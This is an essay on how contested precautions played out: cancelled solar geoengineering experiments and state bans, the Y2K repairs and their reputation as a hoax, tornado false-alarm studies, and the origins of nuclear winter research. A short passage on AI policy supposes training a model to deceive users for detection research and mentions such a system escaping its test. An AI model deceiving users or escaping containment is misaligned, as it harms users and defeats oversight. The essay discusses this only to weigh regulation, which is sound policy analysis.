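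On 4 May the city announced that it had told the researchers to stop, citing possible health concerns. It also said the work violated the museum's lease on the city-owned pier. In City of Alameda's *City responds to questions*, officials acknowledged that they had no indication of a threat to health or the environment. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reported that the city's experts later found little or no risk.

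The council nevertheless voted unanimously in June not to let the tests resume. *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (City of Alameda, 2024) lists its concerns: neither the city nor the public had received notice before the study began, the researchers had not approached the regional air and water agencies, and council members wanted more analysis of the health effects, partly because young people visited the area. Campaigners had made the same complaint about secrecy. *City of Alameda puts a stop* (Hughes and Rangani, 2024) states that the council acted after learning that the tests were going on without public notice or council review.

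The health concern was weak, given what the city's own experts had found. The complaint about notice was much stronger, because a landlord can reasonably object when a tenant's guests start an experiment without asking, even if the experiment is safe.

### Whose consent

Members of Harvard's advisory committee published their lessons in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, *Science*, August 2024). They argue that standard or centralised rules, made before an experiment is under way, can reduce the tensions they encountered. One member gave a franker account in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. Harvard set up the committee in 2019, several years after planning began and too late to influence the early decisions. Outsiders accused it of existing only to justify the project. The committee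 and the scientists also struggled over which of them should lead the consultation, and the member concluded that a research team needs as much expertise in social science as in engineering.

In its final report the committee advised researchers to begin consulting as early as possible, include social scientists, avoid assuming what local people will worry about, and plan how they will respond. This is sensible advice, but it treats the lack of consultation as a fault that better planning could fix, and opponents often objected to the technology itself. In *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, the Saami Council maintains that there was no acceptable reason to conduct SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else, and describes technology that would put humans in control of the atmosphere as "completely new and foreign for us". Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental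 Network called solar geoengineering a violation of Indigenous beliefs about the harmony of earth and sky.

These opponents objected on grounds of consent and Indigenous rights, which a reply about the weight of the powder did not address. Consent has little value unless people can refuse, and the Saami Council had refused. Its right to a say over a launch site among Saami communities is easy to defend, but a right to stop the experiment everywhere is harder to justify because other peoples might want the answers. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) notes that Indigenous peoples are among the most vulnerable both to climate change and to any environmental effects of geoengineering. Ignorance about the technology could therefore harm them too, though they may still prefer to do without it.

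The ETC Group also argues, on scientific grounds, that small experiments cannot show how solar geoengineering would affect the climate. This is true of rainfall and monsoons, which a one-kilometre plume cannot affect. But SCoPEx would have measured chemical reactions and particle behaviour, which climate models must get right before anyone can trust their results for ozone. Opponents who consider the technology too dangerous should want those measurements, unless they think any research makes deployment more likely. Many of them do think so, and more data would not change their minds.

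### Iron in the ocean

A dispute over ocean fertilisation had already led to international decisions on small experiments. Plankton in some oceans grow slowly for lack of iron, and adding it can make them bloom and absorb carbon dioxide. Some of the carbon sinks when they die. In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until it had an adequate scientific basis, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters. The exception was of little use to scientists because most waters that lack iron are far from the coast. In October 2008 the parties to the London treaties on dumping at sea took a more workable position, allowing legitimate research case by case. LOHAFEX, a German and Indian expedition, sailed for the Southern Ocean in January 2009. Environmental groups protested, and the German research ministry suspended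 the experiment, obtained independent assessments and then let it proceed. The scientists spread several tonnes of iron over about 300 square kilometres. Small animals ate much of the resulting algae and little extra carbon sank, which weakened the commercial case for the method.

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada without a permit, a far larger release than any at Kiruna or Alameda. The company wanted to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Residents of Old Massett, an Indigenous Haida village, had voted to finance the work, but the council of the wider Haida Nation distanced itself from it, and Canadian officials opened an investigation. The episode showed that a private group could ignore rules that had delayed a research ship three years earlier.

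### Start-ups, bans and a British programme

In 2022 Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering, and the company said it would halt its work there. The ETC Group describes this as a ban, but Scientific American reports only that the government said it would impose one. Make Sunsets carried on in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" and was still launching balloons in 2025, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). In July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its powers and had demanded information from at least one start-up that released sulphur dioxide. It has not issued rules for the technology.

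Three physicists founded Stardust Solutions in 2023, and it has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, September 2026). Its particles are proprietary, although a disputed patent had troubled SPICE and key members of the Harvard team had promised to file no patents. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned outdoor experiments from as early as April. Critics, including Cornell University researcher Douglas MacMartin, thought it was moving far too fast and disclosing too little about its materials.

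Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 American states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, by Hester and Segall's count. Tennessee passed the first ban in April 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Much of the support came from believers in "chemtrails", the false idea that the trails behind aircraft contain secretly sprayed chemicals. About one in ten Americans believes this. Florida made some forms of geoengineering and weather modification a felony with fines of up to $100,000, required public airports to file monthly reports, and opened a website where citizens could report anything suspicious in the sky. The state has recorded no violations, and its environment department had received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years.

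The bans also threaten cloud seeding, which is unrelated to solar geoengineering and adds particles to clouds to produce more rain or snow. Five states that have passed or proposed bans run cloud-seeding programmes. In Wyoming, a bill against geoengineering failed by 24 votes to 38 in February 2026. But Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) reported that legislators had ended the state's aerial cloud seeding and its funding for ground-based seeding the year before. Water managers there regard seeding as protection against drought.

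Most of the bills have failed. Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counted 70 in the latest legislative sessions, only one of which became law. Louisiana's legislature passed a bill in 2026 specifying that the state's ban covers particles from fuel burned in an aircraft engine to change the weather or the sunlight (Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026)). By November Alaskans were turning away from bans and towards permits, according to Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). Hester and Segall also favour permits, arguing that a blanket ban leaves a state unable to distinguish trivial releases from serious ones or to require monitoring and reporting. The federal weather agency can only collect reports, and federal auditors estimated in February 2026 that 78 per cent of the initial reports contained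 an error.

Britain, where SPICE had failed, took the opposite course. In 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, committed about £57 million to 21 projects on cooling the climate. Five included plans for outdoor experiments, and ARIA required the researchers to publish environmental assessments and consult local people first. The ETC Group says these experiments break international moratoria, but that is doubtful, at least for the smallest tests. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity extended an earlier decision to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. The text, which the Keutsch Group quotes, exempts small studies done in a controlled setting after a thorough assessment, though lawyers could still argue over whether open air counts as a controlled setting.

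### Whether the cancellations caused any of this

Make Sunsets began its launches in 2022 and Stardust's founders started their company in March 2023, so neither could have started in response to the end of SCoPEx or to Alameda. SPICE and the Swedish flight were cancelled early enough to have influenced them, but the founders give other reasons. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said he feared that governments would need the technology in a decade and find the engineering unfinished (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). His investors are betting that heat will drive governments to pay. Perhaps companies saw an opening because universities had done so little, but a chemistry experiment with two kilograms of chalk would not have changed that.

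The American bans are even harder to blame on the cancellations. People who think that aircraft are already spraying them would be alarmed whether or not a balloon flight was cancelled. Anti-vaccination organisations coordinated many of the state campaigns. Michael Gerrard, a law professor who sat on the SCoPEx committee, attributes the bills largely to misinformation (Levitan 2026, in *Beyond the Ban*). News of real experiments may have made the conspiracy theory sound more plausible, but that would be an effect of the research and its publicity, not of the cancellations. Mexico's announcement followed Make Sunsets' launches. In Britain, ARIA's programme shows that cancelling SPICE did not permanently rule out work on the subject.

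The best evidence of harm concerns openness. After the Swedish flight was cancelled, one of SCoPEx's lead investigators told an interviewer that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The committee member who quotes him fears that others will draw the same conclusion. But the researchers in Alameda got into trouble for telling people too little. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations official, said in September 2026 that policymakers' attitudes were shifting, mostly "behind closed doors". Two months later, researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). But politicians discuss many unpopular subjects in private, so these signs of secrecy prove little about the cancelled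 tests.

The cancellations probably did more harm by leaving gaps in public knowledge than by driving anyone to act. If SCoPEx had flown and published its data, scientists would have had better measurements for judging a company's claims about a secret particle, and officials would have had some practice in supervising a tiny release before anyone asked to make a large one. Reflective, a research organisation, now proposes an experiment with at least two releases, each of about ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide, or five thousand times SCoPEx's upper limit. Its research plan starts from the complaint that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly (Gruener, 2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*). Three small tests would not have answered that question, but they might have made the next experiment a smaller step.

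Waiting for international rules has not helped either. In 2012 Watson cited the lack of rules as a reason to stop, and since then the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. Campaigners celebrated when the second was withdrawn in 2024, because they feared that rules for research would make the technology respectable. Scientists who promise to wait for agreed rules therefore allow people who oppose any such rules to block their experiments.

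AI policymakers face a similar choice when they write rules for dangerous experiments, such as training a small model to deceive its users so that researchers can learn how to detect deception. A law that treats this like selling a deceptive product would mostly stop researchers who publish their methods, and could leave secretive companies or foreign laboratories untouched. A permit that becomes harder to get as the possible harm grows would be better than a ban, provided that regulators judge the harm by what the system could do if it escaped the test. Even a small AI experiment may be harder to contain than a small release of chalk. Researchers should also tell the people nearby, and anyone whose systems or data they will use, before they start. Alameda's council learned of the salt spray experiment after it began and had good reason to be annoyed, even though Alameda's experts later found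 little danger in the spray.

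## The year 2000 computer problem and its reputation as a hoax

Opponents stopped the geoengineering tests before anyone could learn much from them, but governments and companies acted on the warning about the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem. Most estimates put the cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided that the danger had never existed. Engineers and sceptics still disagree about how much the spending did to prevent failures.

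### Two missing digits

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1999 became 99. Subtraction still worked while both dates fell in the same century. To find the age of a child born in 1995, a program running in 1999 would compute 99 − 95 = 4. In 2000 it would compute 00 − 95 = −95. Depending on how the programmer had written the next step, the program might then stop, print a negative age, or drop the minus sign and treat the child as 95 years old. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin calculated a child's age as 95 and so denied the parents a state subsidy for families with children.

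Interest calculations went wrong in the same way. A bank that lent $1,000 at 5 per cent simple interest on 1 January 1998 should have earned $100 by 1 January 2000. A program using two-digit years would calculate the period as 00 − 98 = −98 years and credit the borrower with $4,900, or charge the borrower that amount if it dropped the minus sign. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, because its computer treated *The General's Daughter* as a hundred years overdue.

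Programs also compare dates, and those that store years as two digits place 2000 (00) before 1999 (99). In the late 1980s, the story goes, the British retailer Marks & Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. The same ambiguity affected people born in the nineteenth century. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona, in the United States, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88".

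Most of these examples come from *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a 2017 lecture by the British software engineer Martyn Thomas. He led Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and later audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic controllers. Thomas explains that storing years as two digits was sensible in the 1960s, when a punched card had 80 columns and storage was very expensive. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress that nobody had expected them to last more than a few years.

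Several smaller faults could cause errors at about the same time. The year 2000 was a leap year because it is divisible by 400, but some programmers knew only that century years usually are not leap years. Others had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Many personal computers had clock chips that counted only the last two digits of the year, and some of these computers gave the year as 1980 when they restarted after the rollover.

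### The systems at risk

Business systems depended most heavily on dates. Payroll, pensions, insurance and accounting all involve calculating periods of time, and many large organisations still did this work on mainframes with programs from the 1960s and 1970s.

People feared that the fault also lay in embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, factory controllers, medical machines and power stations. A British government brochure of 1998 put the number of embedded systems worldwide at around seven billion and reported that about 5 per cent had failed tests, as had between 50 and 80 per cent of the more sophisticated ones. But a device could fail a test merely by printing the wrong date. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers and found that only about 83 used dates. About 4 per cent of those, or three or four controllers, had a fault.

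Forecasts of embedded chip failures fell sharply as engineers tested more devices. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which oversaw the repairs, wrote in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that analysts had projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999 they predicted 0.001 per cent. Across seven billion devices, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to 70,000.

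### What the repairs cost

Programmers had three main remedies. They could expand every year to four digits, which was the most reliable but meant changing every program and database that exchanged dates. They could use windowing, which left the data alone and added a rule that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The child born in 95 would then be 2000 − 1995 = 5 years old. Windowing was cheaper, but it failed if two connected systems used different cut-off years, and it only postponed the problem. Or a company could buy a new system, which suppliers and consultants often recommended because it earned them more.

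Nobody agreed on how to count the cost. Many organisations estimated it at a dollar per line of code. Most of the estimates below appear in the Senate committee's report. One of the others comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which national coordinators set up under United Nations auspices with World Bank money. Another appears in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), by an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999.

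| Estimate | Source | Coverage and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| $300–500 billion | Thomas | World; he says it is not well evidenced |
| $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist | World; the Senate report gives no method |
| $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a research firm | World, including $134 billion in the United States |
| $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide |
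| $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States |
| $100 billion | US Department of Commerce | American government and business |
| $8.34 billion | US Office of Management and Budget | American federal government only |
| A$12 billion | Australian government | Australia; Quiggin suspects it is too high |

The federal figure is the most reliable, because agencies had to account for the money. Estimates for the whole American economy differ by a factor of more than two. All of them probably overstate the extra cost, since the Commerce Department noted that some of the spending went to purchases that companies would have made later anyway.

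### Engineers and prophets

Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, drew wide attention to the fault in 1993 with an article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, which supplied the headline "Doomsday 2000". He predicted that the fault would cost the computer industry billions of dollars. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, de Jager says he only wanted people to test their systems. In 1999 a newspaper asked to photograph him with his survival supplies, but he had none.

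Other people did expect collapse, which they abbreviated as TEOTWAWKI ("the end of the world as we know it"), and some looked forward to a simpler society afterwards. *Time* put an apocalyptic scene on its cover in January 1999, and NBC broadcast a disaster film that November. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) reports that some Americans stocked up on food, water and guns.

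The two groups were sometimes hard to tell apart. The International Y2K Cooperation Center warned in 1999 that unrepaired factory controllers could bring "catastrophic shutdowns". FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. Thomas was fairly confident by the end of 1999 but still stored dried food and filled his baths with water.

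Official forecasts became calmer as the work went on. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported that by March 1999 Bennett's committee expected some disruption but no long breakdown of essential services. Before the rollover, President Clinton predicted "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* later revealed that the Australian Treasury had thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. A quiet New Year would not have greatly surprised a reader who followed these forecasts, but the magazine covers reached many more people.

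### Faults found before the rollover

Engineers found many faults by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in Michigan in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998 and the computers shut down its reactor, though Thomas cites only a web page for this. Visa found that one in ten of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and it asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while. On BP's oil platforms, consultants corrected an error that would have caused significant disruption, and BP told them that this discovery alone had justified the whole programme.

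Other faults appeared in ordinary use. On 31 December 1996 the control system of an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days already counted from 366. The programmer had not allowed for an answer of zero, and the system shut down and damaged equipment. That was a leap-year error, but it showed that a trivial date mistake could damage a factory. In the last days of 1999, British card machines that looked four working days ahead began to reject valid cards, and retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales. Surveys before the rollover found that more than 70 per cent of companies had already had some Y2K trouble, but the public had heard about almost none of it.

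### Failures in 2000

The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported problems after 1 January and found that none had caused serious disruption. About $50 million in Medicare payments to American health providers arrived a day late. Wind-shear warning systems at several airports displayed an error until technicians restarted them. Seven American nuclear power plants had minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. This makes Thomas's figure of 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries doubtful, especially because the news report he cites is no longer online. The leap day caused few further problems. Government Executive's *Y2K leap year causes no major computer glitches* (2000) mentions longer queues at a Washington airport, where the baggage porters' computers did not recognise 29 February.

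The worst documented harm took longer to discover. PathLAN, a program used by nine British hospitals, had worked perfectly for ten years but began miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth in January 2000. The risk of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the error distorted screening results. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. The mistake was found only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

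Some failures came from the repairs. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the rollover, and it received very little data from five satellites for several days after. A telephone company had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory after its Y2K update filled the government listings with errors.

The lists are incomplete and not very reliable. The committee could not check the reports, and its list includes power cuts and telephone faults with no stated link to dates. But organisations had good reason to keep quiet. De Jager points out that a bank would risk a run if it announced that it could not move money between accounts. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had described some in each. Senator Bennett says in Deseret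 News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk.

### Thomas and Quiggin

Thomas argues that the date change caused little disruption mainly because engineers had found and corrected a huge number of faults. The largest companies were at the centre of the major supply chains and had fixed their own systems first, so failures did not spread from one firm to the next. Countries that started late could use the tools and corrected products that others had paid for. He also accepts the sceptics' points that systems depended on one another less than people had feared, and that suppliers, consultants, headline writers and religious sects had all exaggerated the threat.

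Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation, and left the rest until something went wrong, a policy he calls "fix on failure". Offices already coped with software errors every week. Date calculations had always been a common source of mistakes, so competent designers did not let anything vital depend on them. He was especially sceptical about embedded chips. If a device still works after a battery change resets its clock, it does not depend on knowing the date.

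He also argued that the evidence was available in time. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The forecast proved right, but the reasoning had two weaknesses. Most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so the lack of failures in 1999 was partly a result of the work whose value he was questioning. The performance of accounting software that looks ahead to the next financial year was also weak evidence of how a controller that reads only today's date would behave in 2000.

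Quiggin's explanation of why organisations overspent is more convincing. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown, perhaps in court. A manager who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing happened he could say that the checks had worked. Under the prevention paradox, successful prevention looks like a false alarm. Pointless prevention looks the same, and the people who paid for it have no reason to find out which kind they bought. Australia's 17-page report on its national programme contained no attempt to weigh costs against benefits.

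Each man also had a stake in the answer. Thomas had sold Y2K services, and Quiggin had published his scepticism before the event.

### Italy and the small firms

The best evidence for Quiggin's view is that places that did much less to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Little went wrong in either country. Millions of small American firms that had ignored the warnings also opened as usual in January. The President's Y2K council said that such firms had probably fixed small faults quickly without telling anyone, which is what Quiggin had recommended.

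Defenders of the repairs reply that these firms and countries had help from suppliers. Software companies sent corrected versions to customers everywhere, so that, as The Conversation puts it, people who prepared protected those who did not. Some incidents in the Senate report support this, since the fixes evidently existed and other customers had received them. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update lost access to its accounts. Quiggin answers that if relying on other people's work was so easy, Australia should have done the same. That might have been good advice for Australia, but somebody had to write the fixes first, and a supplier's update could not repair a program that a bank had written for itself in 1975.

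A second reply is that these countries depended less on computers. To show this, the international centre divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for its number of computers. The United States spent about $195 a line and Italy $97, a much smaller gap than critics had supposed. But these figures appear to cover only 1999. The same research firm put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 a line. If Italy had spent little before 1999, the real gap was closer to eight to one. Still, Italy spent about $2.5 billion that year, so it did not ignore the problem. Quiggin adds that the less advanced countries should have suffered more, since they relied on older machines.

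Late starters also paid less for the same work. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of mainframe code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers grew scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. A program of 300,000 lines that would have cost at least $300,000 to repair in 1996 might have cost about $10,000 by the end. Early starters had also learned which kinds of equipment contained the fault, so nobody had to test every lift again. This explains how Italy could do so much in a few months. It also suggests that many early starters could have waited, though not all, since the tools would not have improved without customers.

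Some latecomers set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand. In Italy, court computers broke down in Naples and Venice, and a system in Bari erased its data for 1999. But if the fault had been really dangerous, a country that had neglected it should have had more failures than these.

Every country with many old business systems made some repairs, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The comparison with Italy is strong evidence against the need to check fax machines and microwave ovens, and against the claim that every small firm needed a consultant. It is much weaker evidence about large banks, card networks and hospital laboratories, where tests had found faults that would have stopped the work or corrupted the results. Quiggin seems to accept this. Twenty-five years later, in a discussion below his essay *Y2K*, he agreed that for large organisations with systems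 that needed correct dates, the problem was "a big deal" and the repairs were a success. He still thought it wasteful to look for every possible error in tax software, which goes wrong for other reasons all the time.

### How Y2K became a hoax

The year 2000 problem gained its reputation as a hoax within a week of the rollover. On 2 January federal officials called the rollover a major managerial accomplishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). The next day Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* (2000) presented both the government's probable answer, "This is what prevention looks like", and the suspicion that the problem had all been hype to pay lawyers and consultants. By 6 January a New Zealand columnist was answering people who said that consultants had invented the bug (Rankin, *Rankin On Thursday*, 2000). In February the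 international centre reported that such second-guessing had become the main issue for national coordinators.

The suspicion had some basis. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, so customers had to replace it. The useful work was dull and out of public view. One programmer told Uenuma that his reward for a five-year project was lunch and a pen. Companies that had found serious faults did not want to publicize them, so the public knew only that collapse had been predicted and that the morning of 1 January was quiet.

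Thomas and The Conversation both complain that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, but neither offers evidence that anyone takes climate change less seriously because of it. Quiggin (2009) observed in *An echo of Y2K* that self-described climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K programme while it lasted, and he had not noticed any of them supporting his own doubts. Once the date had passed safely, Y2K became a staple of their rhetoric, and one Australian think tank began its commentary on 15 January 2000. They seem to have used Y2K to support a view they already held. It may have made their argument more persuasive to undecided listeners, but nobody appears to have measured that.

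### Tornado warnings and the false-alarm effect

The best research on whether false alarms weaken later warnings concerns the weather, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and record which ones came true. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, and allowed for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would cause 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. This is a large effect, but their data covered only casualties, not whether people had ignored a warning.

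In a 2015 review, Joseph Trainor and his colleagues found the earlier evidence mixed. They also surveyed the public and found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action, which fits the casualty figures. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents believed the ratio to be, and people disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm.

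JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They ran four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were in fact more likely to shelter.

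The two survey teams agree that people have little idea how often their local warnings are wrong, but disagree about whether the actual false alarm rate affects behaviour. Perhaps people learn from a few wasted trips to the basement without being able to state a percentage. Or tornadoes may be deadlier in counties with many false alarms for some other reason, such as weaker housing, which a statistical model may not fully capture. Southeastern residents may also be unusual, because they live with frequent and dangerous tornadoes.

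An experiment can avoid comparing unlike places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of winter nights. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, which gave some groups more false alarms than others. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. However, the losses were only points in a game, and people may respond differently to a tornado warning.

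Together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably do some harm, though how much is uncertain, and that stating a probability helps. They apply to Y2K only loosely. The same office issues repeated tornado warnings about the same danger, while Y2K happened once. None of the four studies tested whether a false alarm about one danger makes people doubt experts on another, which is what Thomas fears. Engineers also removed at least part of the Y2K danger, whereas a tornado warning does nothing to stop the tornado. The public disagrees about what counts as a false alarm even for tornadoes, which are easier to check, so it is not surprising that people still disagree about Y2K.

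Anyone who predicts that AI will cause a particular harm by a particular year should say how likely it is, what would count as the harm, and how the odds would change if companies and governments acted to prevent it. Otherwise, if the year passes without the harm, critics will call the prediction a hoax, supporters will credit the precautions, and neither will be able to prove it. AI developers should also record the dangerous faults they find and fix, including what the system did, what would probably have happened in use, and which change fixed it. They should keep the unrepaired version, if they can do so securely, so that outsiders can repeat the test. In the year 2000 case, the public has only second-hand word that one error on BP's platforms justified a whole repair programme. The record should include expensive checks that found nothing, so that later officials know which precautions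 to skip.

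## Nuclear winter: warning, backlash and return

Nuclear winter cannot be tested without a nuclear war, whereas predictions about the year 2000 problem could be checked from 1 January 2000. In 1983 five American scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could freeze the land even in summer and starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. By 1986 other researchers were finding milder cooling, and critics had accused the five of presenting a political campaign as science. Research almost stopped in the mid-1990s and began again in 2007. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate.

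### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off enough heat to start fires kilometres away, and its blast starts more by breaking gas lines. If there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. A firestorm burns almost everything inside it and carries smoke much higher than an ordinary fire. The most important part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, because it absorbs sunlight well.

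How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. Rain clears most smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the weather, and its air grows warmer with height, so it hardly mixes up and down. Particles that reach it can stay for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered. Sunlight may lift the soot higher by warming it. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes this process as poorly understood.

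Sunlight fades quickly as smoke thickens. If the smoke only absorbs light, the fraction of sunlight that gets through is e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of soot overhead. At τ = 0.1 the ground loses about 10 per cent of its sunlight. At τ = 3.5 it receives only 3 per cent. Doubling the soot from there leaves 0.1 per cent, but the ground was already nearly dark, so it gets little colder. A war that produced half the smoke of another could therefore be almost as bad.

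Land cools within days, but the oceans cool slowly. Less water evaporates from a cooler surface, so less rain falls. Harvests can fail without months of frost, because one freezing night at the wrong time can kill a rice crop, and a summer a few degrees cooler than usual may end before grain ripens.

### The 1983 calculation

Paul Crutzen and John Birks first drew attention to the smoke in 1982, but they did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. The group that did had begun by studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues saw that the surface beneath it was much colder than usual. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, which agreed with measurements. They then joined Richard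 Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years, and Thomas Ackerman. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

Their one-dimensional climate model calculated temperature at different heights in a single column of air, once over land and once over ocean, using the year's average sunlight. It therefore had no seasons and no winds to carry warmth from the sea to the land.

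The group ran several dozen scenarios. In the main one, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 5,000 megatons, 20 per cent of it on cities and industry. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. About a month after the war, land temperatures fell to roughly −20°C, and they stayed below average for 300 days. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C.

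In the most surprising scenario, only 100 megatons were used, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, but all of them on cities. The cold was almost as severe as in the main case. Bombing cities produces soot, while bombing missile silos in open country produces dust, so the choice of targets could matter more than the number of megatons.

### *Parade* before *Science*

Almost 100 scientists reviewed the group's findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, before they were made public. Sagan announced them on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The next day he opened a conference in Washington by saying he wished his subject were "only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), one of the people promoting the story thought the American invasion of Grenada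 days earlier had helped it, because the military had kept reporters from covering the invasion and they needed something else to write about. *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December, so for nearly eight weeks scientists who had missed the April meeting could read the −25°C figure in *Parade* but had no journal paper in which to check the method.

In *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) said that he and his colleagues might have overlooked something and that the effects might be milder than they had predicted. He argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence required, but ended with a general appeal to save civilisation rather than a specific demand.

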